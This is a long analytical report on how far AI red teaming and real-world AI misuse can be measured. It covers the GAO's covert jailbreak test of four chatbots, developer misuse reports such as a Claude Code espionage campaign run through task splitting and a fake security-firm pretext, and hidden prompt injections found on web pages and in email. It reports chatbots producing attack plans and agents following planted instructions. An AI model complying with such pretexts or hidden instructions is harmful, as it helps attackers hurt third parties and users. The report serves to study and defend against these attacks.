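The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers didn't know about the tests. Companies lack this element of surprise when they test their own models.

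Senator Maggie Hassan requested the investigation, and GAO released its report on 18 November. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators used survey and web traffic data to choose four popular products. They randomly assigned two products to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. Random assignment kept them from giving a scenario to the chatbot they expected to handle it worst.

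Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026) explains that the government investigators posed as ordinary users. Each product refused some requests or otherwise activated its safeguards, but the investigators used jailbreaks to get past them all. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* states that in less than 12 hours of testing, each product supplied information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack.

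GAO checked this material through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It judged the plans largely viable, although it didn't test every instruction and found some factual errors, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Consulting outside experts made this check stricter than using a judge that counts any on-topic answer as a success. GAO assessed whether the information was useful for planning, not whether an attack would succeed.

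The test also covered safeguards that competitions leave out, such as account monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether they did so for safety or by mistake. Deleting an answer does little good once the user has read it.

### The companies' objections and GAO's replies

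Anthropic objected that GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance and that the results didn't support comparisons between products. GAO agreed. Each chatbot faced only one of the two scenarios, and the published findings don't identify which product gave which answers.

Four failures in four tests would also be weak evidence of a general failure rate. Even if the tests were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 47%, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. But GAO's central finding, that determined users obtained such information from each of these four products that spring, doesn't depend on a general rate.

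Anthropic also pointed out that GAO hadn't compared the chatbots with an ordinary web search. This is the more serious objection, because a chatbot that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little danger. GAO accepted that the details weren't new and that many were available online, but argued that the chatbots helped produce in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months" (report quoted in CBS News, *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*, 2026).

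But GAO didn't measure how long the same work would take without a chatbot, so the claim about weeks or months is an informed estimate. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope. In such a comparison, similar people would do the same task, only half of them with a chatbot, and experts would grade the results without knowing who had used one.

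OpenAI questioned how much of the material had come from ChatGPT. The investigators had assembled the plans from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, so a reader could easily credit a chatbot with something an investigator already knew. GAO replied by pointing to its description of the method and maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. Outsiders can't check this because GAO withheld the prompts to avoid helping anyone repeat the exercise.

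That secrecy also caused trouble for Anthropic, which said it couldn't verify the findings. The company didn't dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In its letter to GAO, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, it asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the prompts would be reckless, but sharing them privately, as researchers did with EchoLeak, would let the developer fix the weakness.

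Google and OpenAI both said that GAO had tested older models. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) identifies the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the company had made considerable safety improvements since then, including in its GPT-6 models, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). This is a good reason not to apply the findings to the chatbots on sale in November, but it doesn't change the risk people faced in the spring, when the public was using the tested models. Expert checks and company replies take months, so the results of a covert test like this will nearly always describe an older product.

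SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, offered a different explanation. It said it moderates accounts according to risk and that the paid American accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones. This may be sensible for ordinary customers, but an attacker can also pay for a subscription.

To support its claim of progress, OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 ChatGPT responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. OpenAI had judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and said Astra refused the prompts behind them. GAO didn't independently verify these claims.

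Like any fixed set of attacks, the replay can't show what the investigators would have achieved by adapting to Astra's refusals. A better test would give new investigators the same goal and several hours with the new model.

Three responses out of 325 is less than 1%, which makes ChatGPT look fairly safe. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, described a similar discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 prompts. The company had sorted the responses into roughly equal thirds: harmless answers, refusals and redirections to something safer. Walsh, who was looking at whether the investigators reached their goal rather than at the count of responses, replied that they still had.

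Neither count applies to ordinary users. GAO's investigators spent hours almost entirely on asking chatbots to help plan attacks, which most people never do. Estimating the harm from such requests would require knowing how many people make them, how many persist after a refusal, and how many would act on the answer. Neither GAO's test of four accounts nor a competition whose participants were all trying to break the systems can provide those numbers.

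## What is recorded of attacks and harm in ordinary use

Several organisations record attacks and harm that occur outside tests. Two public databases collect cases from the news, AI developers publish accounts of misuse they have caught, and researchers search web pages and email for hidden instructions.

### Incidents collected from the news

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, holds documented cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors check whether each submission meets a threshold for AI involvement. They recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022. Totals for past years change because editors keep adding older cases.

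Checking by hand makes the records more reliable but slower to produce, and the database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is easy to document because a tribunal published its decision. If the clerk notices that her AI assistant has confused two suppliers' bank details and corrects the payment, journalists will not hear about the error.

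The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The monitor gets its news from a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly total, and averaged 326 a month over six months. It records almost as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year.

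Part of the difference comes from the OECD's broad definition of an incident. It covers injuries, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment, whether an AI system causes them directly or indirectly. Automation also introduces errors. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says over 50 companies were implicated in a marketing scheme, but Microsoft had reported about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

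Comparisons over time are also difficult because OECD documentation describes a different method for incidents from before November 2024. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. That share reflects press attention and can fall even as the number of people harmed rises.

Neither total is a count of vulnerabilities in AI products. Stanford HAI's examples from 2025 include scammers who impersonated a Chinese actor with deepfake videos and others who set up fake shops copying the bankrupt retailer Joann Fabrics. The victims lost money or personal data, but the software may have done what the scammers wanted, and testing the clerk's email assistant would not have prevented either scam.

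### The missing denominator

The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. To see what that implies about risk, suppose people had 100 billion conversations with AI products in 2024. (The number is invented, but any other would give the same percentages.)

| | 2024 | 2025, if use stayed the same | 2025, if use doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 233 | 362 | 362 |
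| Conversations | 100 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion |
| Incidents per billion conversations | 2.33 | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Change in the rate | – | +55% | −22% |

The 362 incidents could mean that products became considerably more dangerous or somewhat safer. Even if they became safer, 129 more incidents entered the database than the year before, which matters to the people harmed and to those who deal with the consequences.

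The chance that somebody reports an incident can also change. If $U$ is the number of uses, $h$ the chance of harm per use and $r$ the share of harmful events that reach the database, the expected number of records is

$$N = U \times h \times r$$

A rise in $r$ from 20% to 31% would produce the whole 55% increase with no change in use or risk. Growing press coverage and litigation have probably raised $r$, but nobody has measured by how much.

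Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, excluding China, about AI incidents in their organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one incident, but the affected organisations tended to report more of them in 2025. Among these organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

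The survey still doesn't give a rate per use, because an organisation that doubled its use of AI might have twice as many incidents at the same level of risk. But it suggests that news coverage misses many incidents. If 8% of just 10,000 organisations had an incident, that would be 800 organisations, more than twice the AI Incident Database's worldwide total. Many of those incidents may have been too minor for a news story.

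### Misuse that developers catch

Developers can see misuse that never reaches the news, because conversations with their products pass through their own servers. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in October 2025, OpenAI said that since February 2024, when it began publishing such reports, it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. These are cases the company detected, investigated and chose to publish, so they leave out users it missed and people who run freely available models on their own computers, where developers don't monitor use.

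Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) that government-backed hackers mostly used Gemini for ordinary work such as research, translation and fixing code. Some tried publicly available jailbreaks, which failed. In November 2025 the group described more successful attempts, in which attackers whom Gemini had refused to help then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest.

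The most serious case from 2025 involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the agent against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations.

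The operators split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told the model it was working for a legitimate security company. According to Anthropic, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. It examined targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted stolen data. It also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

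Only a few of the roughly 30 attempted intrusions succeeded. A laboratory test of jailbreaks would have recorded a success as soon as the model complied, but a spy still has to get into the target's network. Jailbreak success rates therefore measure how often attackers complete an early step towards this kind of harm.

Anthropic had access to the conversations, so its account is better informed than a news report would be. But the company was reporting on its own product, and some security researchers complained that it published too little technical detail for others to check. Developers don't usually publish how many accounts they examined or how much misuse they estimate they missed, so their reports, like the databases, can't be used to calculate how common misuse is.

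### Jailbreaks shared online in 2023

An older way to study misuse was to collect the jailbreaks that people shared. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these prompts as jailbreaks.

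At least 803 accounts posted a jailbreak, and nearly four in five did so only once. Twenty-eight accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. People first shared jailbreaks mostly on Reddit and Discord, but from September 2023 about three-quarters of new ones appeared on prompt-sharing websites.

The collection shows that jailbreaking was already a public hobby in ChatGPT's first year. About 9% of the collected prompts were jailbreaks, but this doesn't measure the share of conversations that involved one. Shen and colleagues chose sources where people were likely to share jailbreaks, and a posted prompt might have been used by thousands of people or by nobody.

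### Hidden instructions on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) for text aimed at other people's AI systems. The pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

A program searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. The researchers removed tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed such attacks. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million.

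The operators of the websites had planted four-fifths of these themselves. Two services that scan internet-connected servers supplied more examples, for a total of 15,387. The researchers classified them by purpose, sometimes giving one instruction several labels:

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
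| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these instructions come from website owners who object to AI companies copying their pages or who want better publicity. The 13 written to steal data most resemble the scammer's email, and nine of those are aimed only at the system's confidential developer instructions.

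Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work by giving 13 models the pages containing 100 of them, in four formats, and asking for a summary. Small models followed the hidden instruction in 4.2% of runs and closed-source commercial models in 0.6%. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of runs, when the software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. Some of the low rates for other formats are misleading because long pages exceeded some models' context windows and those models returned no usable summary.

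The prevalence of eight pages in a million is a minimum, because the scan would have missed pages behind a login and instructions in unfamiliar wording or in languages other than English. A website can also show hostile text only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026 and also found mostly pranks, search promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The number of malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute figures, so the increase could be a few dozen instructions or several thousand.

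### Hidden text in email

Email is more relevant to the clerk, but one statistic about it is misleading. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for certain invisible characters, which can carry instructions that a model reads but a person doesn't see. An early version of the search kept matching the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After Microsoft excluded these, the search found about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day.

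The apparent sixtyfold increase in attacks on AI assistants came from a spam campaign advertising dubious business loans. The researchers read a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI system. The senders had put invisible characters inside words like "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise them. The campaign used this trick heavily for about three months, with up to 2.37 million messages a day.

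Most real prompt injections sent by email seem to target AI security tools, unlike the one in the clerk's case. Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all those seen by their company, Sublime Security, are meant to convince these tools that a message is harmless. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes one from September 2025, a fake Booking.com invoice with hidden instructions for the scanner to classify it as "benign".

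In these cases, the scammer uses prompt injection to deliver an ordinary scam. The clerk's assistant does nothing wrong, but the clerk may open the invoice and enter her password on a fake website. Sublime sells protection against such messages and sees only its customers' mail, so its observation is useful evidence of what attackers try, but not of how common these attacks are elsewhere.

Legitimate businesses also try to influence AI assistants. In an earlier study of links in email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 prompts from 31 companies over 60 days. The links, often behind buttons offering an AI summary, opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt combined a request for the summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

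Suppose the clerk clicks such a button on an accounting firm's website. Months later she asks her assistant to recommend an accountant, and it favours that firm. She has no reason to suspect anything, so nobody would record an incident. Microsoft found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported cases no longer worked. The company didn't report how many people had clicked or received biased advice.

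### How the records compare with tests

In the public competition for indirect prompt injection, between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. The real instructions from the web worked in 0.6% to 4.2% of runs, depending on the group of models. These rates are roughly similar, although the tasks and definitions of success differed too much for a strict comparison. How often an assistant encounters hostile text differs much more. Every attempt in the competition was an attack, whereas only about eight in a million pages on the public web contained a detectable instruction.

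Multiplying these figures gives a rough idea of the risk from web pages. If a commercial model summarised pages chosen at random from the scan and followed hidden instructions 0.6% of the time, it would do so about once in 20 million pages:

$$\frac{9{,}676}{1{,}200{,}000{,}000} \times 0.006 \approx \frac{1}{20{,}000{,}000}$$

Most of those instructions would produce only nonsense or a prank. The estimate doesn't apply to targeted attacks, because a scammer who writes to the clerk makes sure that her assistant will read his text. It also covers only summaries, and an agent with tools could do more damage by following one of these instructions.

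### Possible reasons for the gap

Few people may be attempting serious attacks on AI assistants, and the web scans support this. Google suggests a plausible reason: criminals weigh effort against reward, and indirect prompt injection used to be difficult, while the systems it reached could do little reliably. Ordinary fraud also remains easy. The senders of the loan emails could reach over two million inboxes a day without hijacking any assistant. Google expects attacks to increase as agents gain more abilities and criminals automate their own work.

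A scan for familiar phrases finds clumsy attacks most easily, and a theft like the one demonstrated in EchoLeak would probably escape both the scan and the victim's notice. The absence of recorded victims is therefore weaker evidence that no harm occurred through email than it would be for visible harms like Grok's images.

Some organisations don't disclose attacks they know about. The survey's 8% suggests that many incidents never reach a public database, although the figure doesn't separate attacks from accidents. A company that loses invoices through its email assistant may have to tell customers or a regulator about the lost data, but it has little reason to tell the public that prompt injection caused the loss.

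Safeguards outside the model probably stop many attacks as well. Microsoft says over 99% of the messages in the loan campaign triggered checks that didn't depend on the invisible characters, such as checks of the sender's reputation. Those messages were conventional spam, so the figure can't show how well these checks would stop a carefully written prompt injection from a new sender. Permissions can limit the damage from a successful attack, but none of these records shows how often they do.

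The best-supported explanation for the public web is that there are few serious attackers. For email and companies' internal systems, the evidence doesn't show whether there are few attackers or whether attacks go undetected. Developers' own reports show that determined people use jailbreaks, and the main uncertainty is how many succeed unnoticed.

The 2026 data reduce this uncertainty for web pages, because Khodayari and colleagues counted both the hostile pages and all the pages they searched. The data reduce it much less for email. Estimating the clerk's risk would require a provider to publish how many messages its assistants read, how many contained hostile instructions, and how many of those led to a harmful action. Microsoft's two studies and Sublime's report include none of these numbers.

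## How much red teaming has grown

The amount of red teaming is nearly as hard to measure as the number of attacks. Counts of published papers, completed tests, software, job advertisements and company purchases each cover part of it, but most also include work that isn't red teaming.

### Counting research papers

Lin and colleagues surveyed 129 papers and sorted those from 2023 onwards into five types: new attacks, defences, benchmarks, newly observed phenomena, and surveys of other papers. These types cover more than red teaming, since someone can design a filter or review the literature without testing a product. The total is also weak evidence of growth, because researchers choose papers that suit their survey's purpose. *What Counts as Attack Success?*, a later review by Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), covers only 76 papers, but that doesn't mean the field shrank.

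Wan and colleagues found their 76 papers by searching six collections of computer science papers in June 2025 for "red teaming" together with "framework", "taxonomy" or "guideline". The search returned 433 papers. After reading the abstracts, they kept the 99 that tested text-based models or agents. They then read those in full and kept 76, fewer than one in five of the original matches. The search probably missed relevant work, such as company reports and studies of jailbreaks that never use the words "red teaming".

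*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) reports the number of publications on automated red teaming in five databases: 376 in 2022, 569 in 2023, 2,043 in 2024 and 1,352 in 2025. By this count, research output rose more than fivefold in two years and then fell by a third. The fall may be real, or the 2025 figure may be incomplete, since the review came out in February 2026 and databases often take months to list new papers.

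A bigger problem is that the count includes automated attacks on ordinary computer networks. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that their search returned well-known collections of photographs and handwritten digits with no direct connection to red teaming. If the share of relevant papers changed over time, the totals could overstate or understate growth. For example, if 10% of the 2023 papers and 30% of the 2025 papers were about generative models (both shares are invented), the relevant papers would have increased about sevenfold, from 57 to 406, while the published total rose only 2.4 times.

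### Counting tests

Counts of completed tests measure red teaming more directly. Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, counted more than 80 operations from 2021 to October 2024, or roughly 20 a year. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the yearly mix of security and content testing as percentages, so the total doesn't show how quickly the number of operations rose. The team's need to automate part of its testing is better evidence that the work grew.

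The operations also included more tests for content harms in later years. Some of the products were models that Microsoft hosted for customers, and others were complete applications like the clerk's email assistant. The total also depends on how many AI products Microsoft makes, so it could rise even if the team spent less time on each one.

Lin and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic also have their own red-teaming networks, but the existence of a network doesn't show how much testing its members do.

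Public competitions report much larger numbers, but these depend heavily on the format. The four-week Agent Red Teaming Challenge recorded about a hundred attempts for every conversation in DEF CON's 50-minute sessions, while the next large competition recorded far fewer attempts than the Challenge. Attempts are also a poor measure of effort because an automated attacker can make thousands overnight. Despite its expert checks, GAO's covert investigation would add only four products to a count of tests.

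### Free tools for testers

Leon Derczynski, a professor at the IT University of Copenhagen, released a free testing program called garak in June 2023. Its name is short for "generative AI red-teaming and assessment kit". The program sends a model a series of known attacks, runs detectors on the replies to check whether each attack worked, and reports the results. Microsoft released PyRIT, the tool its own testers use, in February 2024.

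A tool's release shows that someone thought the work common enough to automate, but not how many people used the tool. Continued maintenance is somewhat better evidence of use. Nvidia now supports garak, and a new version came out in September 2026, more than three years after the first.

Using a tool such as garak isn't always red teaming in the full sense. A company that runs it once with standard settings has checked its email assistant against a list of familiar attacks, which is closer to a benchmark. A tester who uses the results to design a new attack around the assistant's permissions does more demanding work, but both would count as users of the program.

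### Job advertisements

In September 2026, the SANS Institute, a security training company, screened 10,643 job postings to prepare a guide to AI security careers. That figure is the number of postings screened, not the number of AI jobs found. Geller (2026) reports in *AI security hiring focuses on red-teaming, SOC orchestration and governance* that businesses were seeking "hundreds" of AI security specialists.

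The guide describes ten roles. According to SANS Institute's *SEC536*, employers were hiring for four of them under dedicated titles, including "AI Red Team Engineer". Five others were existing security jobs with AI duties added, and no employer had yet given the tenth a title. SANS has a commercial interest in these roles, since the guide recommends a SANS course for each. But the guide also names employers whose postings SANS read individually, so the new title is clearly in use. The guide covers only one month, and SANS plans the next for December, so it can't yet show growth.

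CyberSN, a staffing firm, does compare years. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 cybersecurity postings in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, down 26.4% from the same months of 2025. Over the same period, postings for AI security engineers rose by 268.3% to 2,409, according to Xataka's *El mercado de la ciberseguridad sufrió un desplome del 26% en EEUU*. The year before, there must have been about 654:

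$$\frac{2{,}409}{1+2.683} \approx 654$$

The increase is large, but these postings still make up only about 1% of the total. The job also covers more than red teaming. AI security engineers look for vulnerabilities in models, protect training data and set up controls against attacks, and CyberSN classes the role as defence. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) notes that the figures count advertised jobs, not hires.

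The number of job postings is uncertain. The trade magazine Intelligent CISO reports that Rob T. Lee of SANS found more than 2,500 active postings for AI and machine-learning security engineers on 21 March 2026, more than CyberSN found in nine months. CyberSN removes duplicates and covers only the United States, which may explain much of the gap. A growth rate is therefore meaningful only if the same organisation counted postings in the same way both times.

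Some popular figures are about something else entirely:

- **AI skills in job postings.** Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* reports that the share of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries that require AI skills rose from 14.2% to 28.5%. These skills include Python and writing prompts, which people also need when they use AI for ordinary security work. CyberSN found no such rise in the United States, where the share of postings that mention AI went from 15.1% to 14.6%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*.
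- **AI used by red teams.** In a 2026 survey of 536 security and IT practitioners, SANS Institute found that 61% used AI in red team work, up from 33% a year earlier. This is red teaming with AI, not red teaming of AI. A tester who has a chatbot draft a fake email to a bank's employees belongs in the 61%, even if the bank has no AI products.
- **AI safety jobs.** LinkedIn says that demand for these roles grew by 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. The category extends from technical research to policy, so many of the people in it never attack a product.

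### Company purchases

In November 2026, the security company CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which makes automated tests for AI systems. Dreadnode's software runs more than 100 known attack methods against models and agents before their release and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the price, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that put it at $95 million.

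Few of the reported prices for similar companies come from the buyers. The table lists the Dreadnode deal and four others from a roundup by Infosecurity Magazine.

| Buyer and company | Price | Status of the price | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, Dreadnode | $95 million | Reported | Tests models and agents before release |
| CrowdStrike, Fiddler AI | $400 million | Reported | Evaluates agents and monitors them in use |
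| CrowdStrike, Pangea (an earlier deal) | $260 million | Reported | AI security |
| Vanta, Pillar Security | – | Not given | Finds, tests, secures and governs agents |
| Palo Alto Networks, Applied Compute | $4.5 billion | Given as the agreed price | Trains and runs open-weight models |

Adding up every deal described as "AI security" would greatly exaggerate spending on red teaming. Applied Compute cost about 47 times as much as Dreadnode, but its business is training and running models. Testing is only one of the things Pillar does, and a company's price doesn't show how much of its value comes from each product.

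Dreadnode is the purest example in the table, but even its price is weak evidence of how much testing is done. A buyer pays for the sales it expects, and the purchase gives existing testers a new employer without adding any. The purchase does show that a large security company thinks customers will pay for this work.

### Old work under a new name

A sceptic might say that much of this growth comes from companies relabelling their penetration testing, content moderation or routine evaluation as "AI red teaming" because the term is fashionable.

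The job data partly support this for penetration testing. SANS says that most of the AI security job market consists of work that existing specialists already do, with AI duties added. CyberSN's figures are also consistent with renaming, since postings for penetration testers fell by 45.9% while those for AI security engineers more than tripled. But postings for insider threat analysts and risk specialists fell even more, by 55.6% and 51.5%, and employers probably didn't rename all those jobs too. CyberSN says it classifies postings by the work they describe, which should catch a simple change of title. But according to Xataka, the searches start from job titles and only some also filter the descriptions, so renaming could still affect the figures.

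Counting red teamers by job title can also hide growth. A penetration tester who adds an AI email assistant to her list of targets is doing new work, but she still counts as a penetration tester. Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's earlier red teams, and its first operations may have differed little from theirs.

Content moderation and red teaming overlap less than they seem to. Moderators judge existing material, while red teamers try to make a product generate it. Judging whether an attack worked also differs from moderation. Wan and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool on 1,040 responses from two attacked models. A human reviewer had marked 48 of them as successful attacks. The tool missed 35 of those and flagged 45 other responses, many of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The tool checks each response without the request that led to it, and it has no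 category for misinformation. One researcher reviewed the responses alone, so another person might have marked some differently, but a refusal to help build a bomb is clearly not a successful attack.

Ordinary evaluation is harder to separate from red teaming, especially in research. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 53 used risk categories from earlier work. The dataset the papers reused most often, AdvBench, is a fixed list of 520 harmful requests from 2023. Researchers can still invent new attacks to get those requests past a model's safeguards, but a study that only runs known attacks on a known list is much closer to benchmarking.

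The objection applies least to indicators of things that hardly existed before ChatGPT. Both garak and PyRIT were built to attack generative models, so nobody could have used them for conventional penetration testing. The same is true of most of what Dreadnode sells. Employers also had little reason to advertise for an AI red team engineer before they had generative AI products to test. Microsoft's count is stronger evidence for its later years, when the team was testing chatbots and assistants, than for 2021.

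These indicators show that the work is new, but most are single events or totals, so they don't give a growth rate. The growth rates come from paper counts and job postings, which relabelling affects much more. The rise in postings for AI security engineers is the most believable of these, because it happened while the rest of the market shrank. But it covers only one country over one year, and the share of those engineers who will do any red teaming is unknown.

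## Why red teaming grew so quickly

Two AI developers published large red teaming studies in early to late 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and when neither developer had a chatbot on the market. Most of the well-known failures came after ChatGPT's release, as did most of the new tools, jobs and company purchases. The failures therefore probably don't explain all of the growth.

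### Red teaming before ChatGPT

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister AI laboratory, used one language model to attack another. The target was an experimental chatbot based on DeepMind's model Gopher. A second copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions for the chatbot, and a smaller model classified 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive. When the researchers rewarded the attacking model for eliciting offensive answers, it succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. PISmith's repetitive attacks suggest that repetition is still a problem for automated attackers.

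Perez and colleagues automated the work because people who write test questions by hand are expensive and find only a limited number and variety of failures. Anthropic instead had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on language models of three sizes, as reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to help train safer versions. These versions became harder to attack as they got bigger, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend.

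Developers had also begun to test models they meant to release. Ganguli and colleagues mention a team of experts who red teamed DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 underwent at least six months of red teaming before its release. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the testing must have started by about September 2022.

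An older failure had some influence. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 Twitter followers. Perez and colleagues cite Tay as an example of the oversights they hoped to reduce, but their paper came out six years later, so a public embarrassment wasn't enough to start rapid growth. Even Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded two years after Tay, didn't focus on offensive output at first.

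### No complete specification

Both 2022 papers give a more general reason for red teaming: nobody can list in advance everything a language model might do wrong.

The clerk's company can test its payroll program against a specification, a document that lists what the program should do in each case. If the program deducts too much tax, a tester can show the mistake with a calculator. Nobody could write an equally complete specification for the email assistant, because the assistant has to respond to any message anyone might send.

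Testers can't try every message either. If a model recognises 50,000 different word fragments, the number of possible messages only ten fragments long is

$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

The payroll program also has too many possible inputs to try, but programmers can sometimes prove a general rule about it, such as that it never pays anyone a negative amount. To prove that an assistant never writes anything harmful, they would first need an exact definition of harm, and people don't agree on one. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate how well 1,000 of the attacks had worked and compared their ratings with those of the original attackers. Agreement was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means no more than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

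Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". None of their recorded attacks tried to get the models to write a harmful program, an obvious gap because the models had been trained on computer code as well as ordinary text. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) makes the related argument that developers can't anticipate a model's specific abilities and outputs before they adapt it to a task.

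The lack of a specification explains why developers search for failures instead of checking a list. It doesn't explain why the search grew so much in 2023, because earlier language models had no complete specification either. It also doesn't force anyone to test, since a developer could limit what the product does, or release it and wait for complaints.

### More products with wider powers

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the growth of Microsoft's AI Red Team to two trends. Models gained new abilities, which gave the testers more to look for, and Microsoft's investments in AI produced many more products that needed testing.

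Red teaming grew partly because models began accepting new kinds of input. In one operation, a model that accepts text and images usually refused illegal requests when they were typed, but often complied when testers put the instructions inside an image. A team that tested only typed requests would have missed this. Agents also add work, because a successful attack on one can do more damage.

Together, the two trends can increase the workload quickly. Suppose a team tests 10 products, each with one kind of input, for five kinds of harm. It has 50 combinations to cover. If the numbers of products, kinds of input and kinds of harm all double, it has 400. This hypothetical example shows why testing by hand soon became impractical for Microsoft.

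Bullwinkel and colleagues did this work themselves, so their account is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations. The dates also fit their explanation, since the team still focused on application security in 2021, two years before Bing Chat. However, the account covers only one company and attributes the growth to technical progress and investment. It leaves out pressure from bad publicity, although Bing Chat received a lot of it. More products also lead to more red teaming only if a company has already decided to test them.

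### Volunteers and public failures

Companies that wanted to test chatbots needed people who knew how to break them, and many of these people had taught themselves. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, when formal red teams for language models barely existed. The participants included software engineers, professors, artists, a penetration tester and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

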